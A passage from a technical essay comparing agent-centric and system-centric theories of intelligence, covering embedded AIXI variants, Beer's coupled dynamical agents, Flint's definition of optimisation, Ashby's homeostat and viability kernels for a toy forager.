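Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the latest action, and $\nu(h, a)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gave to the whole sequence, including the actions. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty and gives every action a probability of one half, while another predicts every action with certainty and gives every percept a probability of one half. AIXI would double the odds in favour of the first hypothesis with each percept. Joint AIXI would keep the odds the same after every full turn, because the two hypotheses predict the whole sequence equally well. A hypothesis that predicted both percepts and actions would soon outweigh them, but it may not exist, since the actions of an agent like AIXI need not follow any computable rule.

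This can prevent joint AIXI from learning a pattern that a person would see almost at once. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment in which each percept is a copy of the action before it. Adapting an earlier theorem about sequence prediction, they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer.

Wyeth and Hutter also proved that the predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, if the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to one. Without rescaling, they add up to less than one because some of the programs in the mixture stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

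The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce a sequence that defeats it. Nobody has shown whether it would succeed or fail in a reasonable environment when it chooses its own actions.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a similar idea for worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after every percept and every action of its own. It works out what it should expect to observe given that it has taken each action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, whereas causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

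The difference matters when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $\alpha$ that its opponent is an exact copy, and that an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability $c$. Its expected rewards are

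$$\text{cooperate: } 2\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)c \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-\alpha)c$$

so it cooperates if $\alpha$ is above one half, whatever $c$ is.

Two copies can also discover that they are copies. Suppose they play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and start with $\alpha = 0.3$. Of the policies they consider possible, half by weight would defect in the first round, and a quarter would defect in both of the first two. Both agents defect in the first two rounds. Making the same move is evidence of having the same policy, so $\alpha$ rises to 0.46 after one round and 0.63 after two. They cooperate in the third round and, according to a proof in the paper, in every round after that. But if a tenth of the weight is on policies that keep defecting for as long as the opponent does, agents that start with $\alpha$ at or below one eleventh never cooperate.

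In the main convergence theorem, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth if it assigns positive probability to the universe it is in. This assumption is demanding because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. The paper satisfies it in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new kind of oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictive mixture. The paper proves that this new oracle exists. It ignores programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. However, it allows only a limited number of questions per action, so the agents have to approximate their plans and look a finite number of steps ahead.

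In repeated games, agents that satisfy the assumption and plan without a limit approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts them. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Two agents that each believe "my opponent cooperates only if I do" will both cooperate, and neither will find out whether the other would have cooperated anyway.

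A causal decision theorist would object that each player's choice has no effect on the other's, and that defecting earns one more whatever the other player does. The paper's answer starts from Occam's razor: a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so it deserves a higher prior probability. The paper also proves that Solomonoff's weights always link the agent's policy to its environment, whichever reference computer is used to define them. This is a good reason to expect similar agents to act alike, but it is a separate assumption that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence when deciding. The paper adopts that assumption partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions.

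### One system or two?

These repairs could be steps towards the system-centric view. The agent now has beliefs about a whole that includes both itself and its environment, and the link between the two affects what it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary, dualistic agent if its initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent. Changing the agent while holding the world fixed also becomes harder, because changing the agent's initial beliefs changes its policy, and therefore the universe it is trying to predict.

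However, the paper uses "coupled" in a different sense, calling beliefs coupled when evidence about the agent's policy is also evidence about its environment. Beliefs about two copies of a program in sealed rooms can be coupled even though the copies never affect each other. A thermostat and a room do affect each other, but someone who already knows how both work learns nothing about one from the other's rule. A joint model of actions and percepts is therefore not by itself a joint model of the dynamics in Beer's sense.

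The repaired agent is also still a maximiser. To choose an action, it extracts a model of its environment from its beliefs about universes, then looks for the policy that earns the most reward in that model. An ordinary agent with that model as its only hypothesis would act the same way, unless the agents used their uncertainty to decide what to explore. There are more extreme forms of embedding. In one, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

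In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as an automaton in a finite part of a world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The same rule updates the agent and the rest of the world. They prove that if the automaton's inputs are exactly the part of its surroundings that determines its next internal state, it is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting in an environment that it only partly observes. The agent-centric description is therefore legitimate, but it is not basic, because it follows from the description of agent and world as one system. If a stray pattern drifts into the automaton other than through its inputs, the condition is not met and the equivalence no longer holds.

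Lewandowski and colleagues also give their agent a goal that needs no external reward, which they call interactivity. An agent has more interactivity when its behaviour keeps growing more complex while remaining predictable from its past, so an agent that stops learning does badly. But interactivity is still a quantity to maximise, and its definition does not require the agent to stay within the limits of survival. These repairs therefore go a good part of the way towards the system-centric view of what to model, but they keep the agent-centric view of what counts as success.

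The forager example shows where even an agent that predicts itself can go wrong. Suppose a sweet berry grows at distance 2 and gives some reward, but a forager that eats it will always walk away from the food afterwards. If the berry affects only the forager's legs, AIXI has suitable hypotheses, because the berry changes how the environment responds to the choice "move towards the food". If the berry affects the part that chooses, AIXI has no hypothesis that fits, because it assumes that it will go on choosing well.

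An agent with beliefs about universes can represent the change, but it may not use what it knows. The version that plans its whole future assumes it will follow its chosen policy at every later step, so it expects to eat the berry and then walk back to the food. A version that plans one step ahead and then relies on its self-predictions would leave the berry alone, provided it had learned the effect, perhaps by watching a similar forager starve. The joint description of forager and world gains one variable, which records whether the forager has eaten the berry. A forager that leaves the food with 4 units of energy, walks straight to the berry and eats it will die two steps later, whichever part of the forager the berry affects.

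## The case for modelling agent and environment as one system

Beer's 1995 framework has room from the start for a berry that changes the part of the forager that chooses, because it lets the environment act on any part of the agent. It consists of two sets of differential equations:

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = A\big(x_A,\, S(x_E)\big) \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_E}{dt} = E\big(x_E,\, M(x_A)\big)$$

The states of the agent and the environment are lists of numbers, $x_A$ and $x_E$, which change according to the rules $A$ and $E$ respectively. The sensory function $S$ turns the environment's state into an input to the agent, and the motor function $M$ turns the agent's state into an input to the environment. Despite its name, $S$ covers everything the environment does to the agent, including a blow or a poison that no sense organ picks up. Each system is open because it takes input from the other, but the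 two together form a closed system with no outside input.

In general, according to *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, the two systems are jointly responsible for what the agent does. A howling loudspeaker is a simple case of joint responsibility. Let $a$ be the strength of the signal in an amplifier and $r$ the loudness of the room, and let a microphone and a loudspeaker connect them with strength $c$:

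$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a + c\,r \qquad\qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + c\,a$$

With the connection cut, $c$ is 0 and both signals die away. Adding the equations shows that the total, $a + r$, changes at a rate of $(c - 1)(a + r)$. The total still dies away if $c$ is one half, but if $c$ is 2 it grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. Neither part howls alone, so studying one with the other disconnected would not reveal the howl. But an engineer who knows both equations and the value of $c$ can predict it, so the parts and their connection together explain it. The equations also don't make the room part of the amplifier, which matters when people draw conclusions about minds from coupling.

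### Walking with and without a sensor

Beer's example in 1995 was a simulated insect leg, which supports the body and pushes it along when the foot is down and swings freely when the foot is up. A network of five neurons controls the leg. Three control the foot and the forward and backward swing, and the other two have no assigned job. One sensor measures the leg's angle. An evolutionary algorithm set the network's 40 parameters (25 connections between neurons, five connections from the sensor, five thresholds and five time constants), favouring networks that made the leg walk further.

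Beer evolved some networks with the sensor always on, some with it always off, and some with it on only part of the time. Networks that always had the sensor usually came to depend on it, and stopped stepping when Beer removed it. If the reported angle is held constant, such a network settles into a fixed state. It steps only because each leg movement changes the angle, which changes the state the network is heading for. Networks that evolved without the sensor produced their own rhythm. Those that had it part of the time could walk without it, but used it to adjust their timing when it was on.

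Suppose one leg lifts its foot when it has swung 30 degrees behind the vertical, and another lifts its foot after one second on the ground. If a full stroke of 60 degrees takes one second on level ground, the legs would look the same there. Uphill, at half the speed, the first leg takes two seconds to complete its stroke, while the second lifts its foot halfway through. If the first leg's angle sensor sticks at the vertical, that leg never lifts its foot again, while the second carries on as before.

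An agent and its environment can therefore share responsibility for a behaviour to varying degrees, and an experimenter can measure the degree by cutting the feedback loop between them. Networks that evolved without a sensor generate the rhythm on their own, although the agent still needs the ground to move forward.

### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

The simulated creature that catches circles and avoids diamonds is a harder case, because the task involves something like perceiving and deciding. It is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall towards it. The circles are also 30 wide, and the diamonds are 42.4 wide from corner to corner. Seven rays spread over 30 degrees serve as its eye, and a ray gives a stronger signal the nearer the object it hits. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which feed two motor neurons that push in opposite directions.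 Each neuron follows the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j + \theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the neuron's state, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of its connection from neuron $j$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gain $g_j$ and bias $\theta_j$ set how easily neuron $j$ becomes active, and $I_i$ is the signal from a ray, if the neuron has one. The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the neuron responds. The environment adds two variables, the object's height $y$ and its horizontal position $x$ relative to the agent:

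$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -3 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,(o_{13} - o_{14})$$

where $o_{13}$ and $o_{14}$ are the outputs of the motor neurons. The ray signals, which depend on $x$ and $y$, are the sensory function, and the equation for $x$ contains the motor function. With 14 neurons and two positions, the coupled system has 16 variables.

Beer ran the evolutionary algorithm fourteen times with minor variations, and seven of the runs produced an agent that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random trials. It first centres any object and then scans back and forth across it. The scans get narrower under a circle until the agent stops beneath it, but under a diamond the agent pauses on its second turn back and then moves away.

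To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the diamond for a circle, at different points in the fall. As the swap came later, the outcome switched back and forth. If the agent had decided at a single moment, only swaps before that moment would have changed the outcome. In the circle trials, the agent was uncommitted while it centred the object, largely committed during its first scan, and uncommitted again during later scans, except at the points where it turned round. The decision became stable only when the agent had almost finished carrying it out.

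Beer also tested the agent on new shapes and found that it distinguishes objects mainly by width. It catches objects up to about 33 units wide and avoids most wider ones, but often catches those about 40 units wide. This second band is unexpected given the task, because those objects are almost as wide as a diamond.

### What the joint dynamics explain

The trajectories of the whole system explain the band. They form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right. Each scan carries the object across the middle of the agent's view, where the bundles cross. With a circle, the bundles cross three times and merge at the fourth meeting, which means the agent catches it. With wider objects, everything happens earlier in the fall, so the bundles miss the fourth meeting and separate. At a width of about 40, they have shifted so far that they merge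 at the third meeting.

If that is right, the bundles should merge at the second meeting when objects are wider still, and at the first when they are even wider. Beer therefore predicted two more bands of mistaken catches and found them, one at widths from about 47.7 to 54.5 and the other from about 59 upwards.

To explain the bundles' behaviour, Beer held an object still at each position in the agent's view and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. That speed is zero in a central region of the view. The top of this region is at a height proportional to the object's width, so the region includes the earlier crossings for wider objects. The agent scans because its neurons respond slowly. By the time they catch up with the object's position, the agent has overshot. It stops only if its neurons have lost most of this momentum when the object enters the central region.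 When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, performance dropped sharply.

Someone who studied only the network would miss much of this. One interneuron has a high threshold, inhibits itself and gets little excitation from the sensors, so it appears to do nothing. Removing it barely affects how the agent treats diamonds, but catches of circles fall from 95.1% to 88.8%, because the neuron matters at one point in the interaction. The network also has no neuron that responds specifically to circles or corners. If an object stops 75 units above the agent, the agent centres a circle and avoids a diamond, but at 50 units it does the reverse. This reversal never matters in normal trials, because the agent has already centred the circle or avoided the diamond by the time the object is that close. Beer concludes that the network by itself does not "know" the difference between the shapes.

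The result also counts against predicting behaviour from goals. When somebody moves the forager's food, its reward predicts its behaviour better than a list of its past moves does. Here, though, the goal of catching circles and avoiding diamonds would lead us to expect the agent to avoid an object 50 units wide, while the joint dynamics correctly predicted that the agent would catch it. An agent-centric researcher can reply that the network is still a policy with a memory, and that simulating it in its environment would reveal the same band. That is true, but the simulation has to include the environment, and by itself it would not explain why the band exists or show where to look for the next one.

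Beer's analysis nevertheless separates agent and environment. It first holds the object's position fixed to see what the agent would do, then lets the position change. Beer holds that explaining the coupled dynamics, rather than just describing them, requires taking the system apart in some such way. Zednik (2011) argues that Beer's explanation resembles a mechanistic one, which accounts for a phenomenon by its parts and what they do. Under the system-centric view, researchers can therefore still analyse agent and environment separately, but they must then put the two back together.

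The evidence is limited because Beer analysed one agent in detail and had not checked whether others solve the task in the same way. The environment is also unusually simple, since the object falls at the same speed whatever the agent does, and the agent affects only their relative horizontal position. Beer defends such models by comparing them to Galileo's frictionless planes, which made a principle clear without describing any real surface. *The dynamics of perception and action* describes how researchers have used similar methods to study people in tasks such as bouncing a ball on a racquet and braking a vehicle.

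### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a stronger conclusion from a much older device. A steam engine tends to speed up when its load falls and slow down when its load rises. An engineer could correct this with a machine that repeatedly measures the speed, calculates how far to adjust the steam valve and adjusts it. That machine would need symbols for speed and steam pressure, and rules for manipulating them. James Watt's governor controls the speed without such symbols or rules. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms hinged to it, and the arms rise as the spindle spins faster. The arms are linked to the valve, so as they rise, less steam enters and the engine slows down.

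Van Gelder gives the angle $\theta$ of the arms from the vertical by the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ is the gearing, $l$ is the length of the arms, $g$ is gravity and $r$ is friction. The spin throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction stops them from swinging forever. A second equation makes the engine's speed depend on the valve, and so on $\theta$. If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the engine's speed, they come to rest at 38 degrees when the engine turns at 5 radians per second and at 57 degrees when it turns at 6.

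Van Gelder thought representation was too simple a relation to describe how the arms' angle and the engine's speed affect each other. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so they may pass 45 degrees at one speed as they rise from 38 to 57 degrees and at quite a different speed as they fall back. The angle is also changing the speed at the same time, so there are no separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting. If cognition works like this, van Gelder argued, it may need no internal representations and no computation.

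The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed about the governor. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), he assessed the dynamicists' challenge and argued that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve responds to the speed only through it. The two philosophers seem to agree about how the device works but disagree about what counts as a representation. If any internal state that tracks something outside and guides action is enough, the governor has one. But so do many simple machines, so we would learn little about a brain from being told that it contains representations. Beer objects to such broad definitions for this reason, and would keep the word for internal states that we can identify and interpret as standing in for something else.

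The governor shows that good regulation does not require a cycle of measuring and calculating. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as planning a journey, where the things that matter are out of sight. Beer grants that the falling-objects task is open to a similar criticism, because the agent always has the object in view. Beer points out that an agent with internal states can act on what it met earlier, and that few people would call every internal state a representation. But the states that support long-range planning might still be representations. In a later talk, Beer treated the conditions under which an internal state represents something as an open question.

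### Optimisation without an optimiser

The leg, the disc and the governor all reliably reach some outcome. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation this way. An optimising system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole system, without assuming that one part optimises another.

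Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function $(x^2 - 2)^2$:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 0.001 \times 4x\,(x^2 - 2)$$

From $x = 1$, the first step gives 1.004. Once the estimate is close, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so about a fifth of it is left after a hundred steps. If someone then changes the estimate to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable in the middle of a calculation.

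However, the basin is smaller than Flint suggests. Flint allows any starting number the computer can store, but a negative number close to zero leads to the negative root, and the program stops at once if it starts from exactly 0. From 16, the first step overshoots to −0.256 and the program again finds the negative root. From 30, the estimates grow without limit. The positive numbers up to about 15.9 all lead to the right answer. This fits Flint's general point that every basin has an edge, but one has to work out where the edge is.

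A tree is Flint's main example of optimisation without an optimiser. It grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling, and can grow back after being cut off at the trunk. Its DNA is not a separate optimiser, because every cell has a copy and no copy can do anything without the rest of the cell. A robot that moves a vase is different, because a small fault in the robot ends the process while a large shift of the vase does not. Flint uses the term duality for the extent to which a system divides in this way, and retargetability for how easily a tiny change can give it a new target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it move the vase elsewhere, but no tiny change to a ball in a valley will make it roll to a different place. The agent-centric picture thus describes one kind of optimising system, and how well it fits has to be checked in each case.

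### How small is a small target?

A commenter on Flint's post objected that anyone can enlarge the basin by adding dummy dimensions. For example, a forager that always stands still will die if it starts in any of the 24 living states where it is away from the food. If death counts as one more state, the basin has 25 states and the target has one. Adding ten switches that only turn themselves off at every step enlarges the basin to 25,600 states but leaves the target at one. The system then seems a thousand times better at optimising, although the switches don't change what happens to the forager.

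One answer, given in Flint's post, is that the configurations must be physical, which rules out switches that exist only in the model. This requirement also helps with the strange conclusion that the forager optimises for death, because death is a single state only in the toy model, while a real corpse can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. But the same reader gave a second example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. Making the variable longer enlarges the basin as much as one likes, and the extra memory is physical. So the ratio of basin to target does not measure how difficult a task is. The reader suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, but suspected that the result would still depend on prior assumptions, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference computer.

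A related problem arises even without dummy dimensions, because whether a set is "small" depends on how it is measured. Suppose a ball is in a parabolic valley 10 metres wide, and the target is anywhere within a centimetre of the lowest point. Horizontal distance and height are both reasonable ways to describe where the ball is, but the target is 1/500 of the valley by horizontal distance and 1/250,000 by height.

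Physics offers a natural way to measure the size of a set of states, which is to count the microscopic arrangements of all the particles. But this measure is a problem for most of the examples. As Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments, there are few ways for a ball's energy to stay in its motion and vastly more ways for it to spread out as heat. If we include the heat, a ball that comes to rest has moved into a much larger set of states. Another commenter generalized the objection: entropy increases in a closed system, so the system's target can never be smaller than its basin.

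Flint had foreseen part of this problem, and proposed either assuming an external power source or asking only what happens within a limited time. Thomas Kwa, also in the comments, proposed adding somewhere for waste heat to go. On Kwa's rough account, a system that narrows its possibilities by some number of bits has to get rid of at least that much entropy. This seems to be the best repair available, but it means the system is no longer closed, and someone has to decide which variables belong to it and which belong to the surroundings that supply power and absorb heat.

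The choice of variables also affects what counts as a target. Flint wrote that a table of moving billiard balls is not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they all stop. A commenter replied that the balls always do stop, and Flint agreed that the table is an optimising system in that sense. Most comparisons hold despite these difficulties. For example, a robot can help a ball get past a barrier that would stop the ball alone, and it would be hard to find a sensible measure by which adding the robot made the system less robust.

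### Is this a theory?

Even with a satisfactory measure, Flint's definition is very broad. *Defining optimization* lists simple attractors as a difficult case and calls them a boring kind of optimisation, since people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. A reviewer of Flint's post argued that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a ball can only roll down the valley where someone put it. To bring back some of this, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment produces an optimising system with the right target, and that its intelligence is more general the more varied the tasks it can solve. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, except that success is judged by what the whole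 system does.

The same worry applies to the dynamical approach as a whole. Beer reports that when the philosopher Patricia Churchland was asked whether it is relevant to think of the brain as a complex dynamical system, she replied, "It's obviously true, but so what?" She wanted to know what research followed from it. Van Gelder and Robert Port had called the approach a worldview as well as a set of tools. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, narrowed the claim to certain classes of dynamical system that do not compute. The narrower claim rules out some systems, but a researcher still has to say which classes it covers, and why thinking belongs in them when a pendulum's swing does not.

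In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer accepts the objection and gives up the idea of a single "dynamical hypothesis", because the work done under that name is too varied. Beer instead proposes a more specific framework that combines dynamics with ideas from research on embodiment, artificial life, and approaches that begin the study of cognition with the biology of living things. It also draws on ecological psychology, which studies perception in relation to an animal's surroundings, and neuroethology, which studies the neural basis of natural behaviour. *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* (2025) finds this too cautious. It reads Beer as endorsing dynamical methods but doubting that cognitive systems simply are dynamical systems. It holds that reality consists of processes at every level, and that models of cognition must therefore be dynamical. The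 success of models like Beer's gives little support to this much larger claim, since one can use differential equations without any view about what reality is made of.

A framework can guide research without being testable itself, as long as the models built within it are testable. For example, Beer's account of the crossing bundles would have been wrong if the agent had avoided every object between 47.7 and 54.5 units wide, rather than mistakenly catching objects in some bands of widths. That result would not have refuted the idea of coupled systems. Utility theory likewise can fail a test only once someone has specified a particular utility function.

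## Viability kernels and the mathematics of survival

Researchers can impose survival as a definite condition on the joint trajectories of an agent and its environment. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) stated this condition in terms of an animal's essential variables. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect whether he lives, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby proposed finding a species' essential variables by disturbing its members in many ways and observing which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has become something very different. Essential variables also tend to fail together. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

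Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. This covers processes inside the body as well as an animal's actions. When blood glucose falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal also gets hungry and eats. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and away as it flares up, which keeps its skin temperature within limits. The adrenal response is inborn, but the cat had to learn, and Ashby wanted to know how a mechanism could change its own behaviour for the better.

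### The homeostat

Ashby's answer was a machine called the homeostat, completed in 1948. It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle. The voltage controlled a current that the unit sent through coils in itself and the other three units. The coils turned the magnets, so each magnet affected all the others.

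The behaviour of the magnets depended on the direction and strength of these currents. With some settings, a magnet that somebody pushed aside returned to the centre. With others, the magnets swung away faster and faster. For a single unit connected only to itself, the difference comes down to a sign. If we ignore the magnet's inertia, its angle $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,x$$

so the magnet returns to the centre if $c$ is negative and runs away if $c$ is positive.

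So far the homeostat is only an elaborate thermostat. Ashby then gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, so the four switches together had 390,625 combinations. Each position changed the direction and strength of the incoming currents, using values from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. The machine therefore tried settings at random and kept the first that worked. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

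To test a single unit, Ashby reversed one of its connections, which made a stable setting unstable. The magnet swung away, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to work. After another reversal, three settings failed before the switch reached one that worked. In a later test, Ashby joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which no one had thought of while building the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that worked. When Ashby removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

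Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot. An autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would keep making every small roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would do so only until the roll was large enough to move its switches. The homeostat does not predict results or compare settings, although Ashby did choose the 45-degree limit.

Random search is slow when many variables must become stable at once. If each of 20 variables independently had a 50% chance of being stable under a random setting, finding a setting that makes them all stable would take about a million trials on average. Ashby accepted that ultrastability is inadequate on its own for large systems in which every part constantly affects every other. He argued that parts of a brain must be able to stay constant for a while so that the brain can adapt piece by piece.

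### The viability kernel

An animal cannot come back from death the way a magnet can swing back after passing 45 degrees, so it has to change what it is doing before death becomes unavoidable. In the 1970s, the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing a theory that can be used to work out when that point is reached.

Let $K$ be the viability region, which contains every state in which the essential variables are within their limits, and let $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$ be the rule for how an action changes the state. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in $K$ forever:

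$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{\, x_0 \in K : \text{some } a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots \text{ keep } x_t \text{ in } K \text{ for all } t \,\}$$

For the forager, $K$ is the set of states with at least one unit of energy. There are 28 such states, and in three of them the forager is at the food with fewer than 4 units. No move leads to those three, because a forager that reaches the food or stays there always has 4 units, so we can leave them out and work with the other 25.

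*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) sets out a method for systems that change in steps, which avoids the impossible task of checking every infinite course of action separately. One starts with the whole region and removes every state from which no action leads to a state in the region. One then does the same with the remaining states, and repeats this until there are none to remove. The states left after $n$ rounds are those from which the system can survive for at least $n$ steps.

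In the forager's case, the first round removes the five states with energy 1 and a distance of 2 or more, because the forager dies on the next step whatever it does. With energy 2 and a distance of 3 or more, it can only move to states that have just gone, so four more go. The next two rounds remove three states with energy 3 and two with energy 4. The numbers in this table give the round in which each state goes, which is also how many steps the forager has left:

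| Energy | At the food | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | – | safe | safe | safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | – | safe | safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | – | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel consists of the 11 safe states, in which the distance is no greater than the energy. A forager with full energy at distance 5 is certain to die, while one with a single unit of energy at distance 1 can live forever. The present value of an essential variable can therefore be a poor guide to whether an animal will survive.

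*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a version of the method that removes state-action pairs, so the result also lists safe actions. The forager has 75 such pairs, and 22 of them are safe. Which actions are safe depends on its spare energy, $e - d$. With none to spare, it must walk towards the food. With one unit to spare, it can also stand still, and with two or more, every action is safe.

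This fits a pattern that Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, expected in economies and other large systems. Such a system carries on as before while it is well within its limits. When it reaches a boundary and is heading outwards, it enters a crisis and dies unless it finds a different control or the limits expand. Aubin placed this crisis at the boundary of the region, but for the forager the boundary of the kernel matters more, because by the time its energy is about to run out it may be too far from the food for any change to help.

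### Fixing the policy

The kernel contains the states from which survival is possible, but whether a particular forager survives depends on its policy. Suppose a forager walks away from the food when it has 3 or more units of energy, and otherwise walks back. Starting at the food, it reaches distance 2 with 2 units left and uses both to return. It repeats this four-step cycle forever. It also survives if it starts with energy 2 at distance 1, because it walks straight to the food and joins the cycle. If it starts in any of the other six states in the kernel, it dies. With energy 3 at distance 2, for example, it takes one more step away and can no longer get back.

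A forager that turns back only at energy 1 dies whatever its starting state. From some starting states it reaches the food once, but it then walks out to distance 3 and has one unit of energy left when it gets there. A forager that always walks to the food and stays there survives from all 11 states. So does one that walks away whenever it has at least two units to spare and otherwise returns, but this second forager has to keep track of its distance as well as its energy.

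Now suppose a headwind doubles the time it takes to walk back. The forager that turns back at energy 2 reaches distance 2 as before, but the return takes four steps and the forager dies on the second. It dies from every other start too, although nothing inside it has changed. If it turned back at energy 3, it would go only to distance 1 and get back safely with or without the wind.

Survival is therefore a property of the policy and the environment together. One can still say that the forager is disposed to survive in still air, but describing that disposition requires mentioning the air.

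An ultrastable forager's random search for a better policy can succeed only if it begins while the forager is still in the kernel. Suppose the forager that turns back at energy 1 has a switch, like the homeostat's, that gives it a randomly chosen new policy when its energy falls to a certain level. If that level is 1, a forager that set out from the food is already at distance 3 when the switch is triggered, and no policy can save it. If the level is 2, the forager is at distance 2 and will live if the new policy takes it straight back.

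### Does the kernel need a chooser?

A state is in the kernel if some course of action from it avoids death. This definition assumes that more than one course of action is available, so someone has to specify the options.

Aubin presented viability theory as an alternative to optimal control, which seeks the course of action with the lowest cost. According to Aubin, optimal control assumes a decision maker who knows enough about the future to assign a cost to every trajectory, and who makes all decisions at the start, even if some depend on later events. Viability theory doesn't need costs or forecasts, but it still needs a set of options at each moment.

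In one of Aubin's examples, the consumers in an economy are automata rather than utility maximisers. They change what they buy at a rate that depends on prices and on what they already consume. If they never spend more than they earn, there is always a course of prices that keeps total consumption within the available supplies. This result doesn't guarantee that a real market would follow that course. Aubin wrote that Adam Smith's invisible hand chooses the prices in a free market, while in a planned economy a planning bureau has to compute them. Either way, something outside the consumers has to select the right prices.

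Replacing "some course of action" with "every course of action" in the definition removes the agent's choice. Aubin calls the resulting set the invariance kernel, and uses it when changes come from disturbances that nobody controls. The forager's invariance kernel is empty, because taking four steps away from the food will kill it wherever it starts. If gusts of wind determined its moves, no state would be guaranteed safe.

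When only one future can follow from each state, "some" and "every" mean the same thing. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, makes this point about differential equations with unique solutions. It also applies to the forager once it has a fixed policy $\pi$, because forager and world are then a closed system with the rule $F_\pi(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. The states from which this system never leaves $K$ are

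$$S_\pi = \{\, x_0 \in K : F_\pi^t(x_0) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

where $F_\pi^t$ means applying the rule $t$ times. $S_\pi$ is a forward-closed set, because the system never leaves it, and it is the largest one within the limits, because it contains every state from which the system survives. It has five members for the forager that turns back at energy 2, and none for the forager that turns back at energy 1.

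$S_\pi$ is therefore purely system-centric, while the kernel mixes the two views. The kernel's standard of success is system-centric, but it also relies on distinguishing what an agent can choose from what it cannot.

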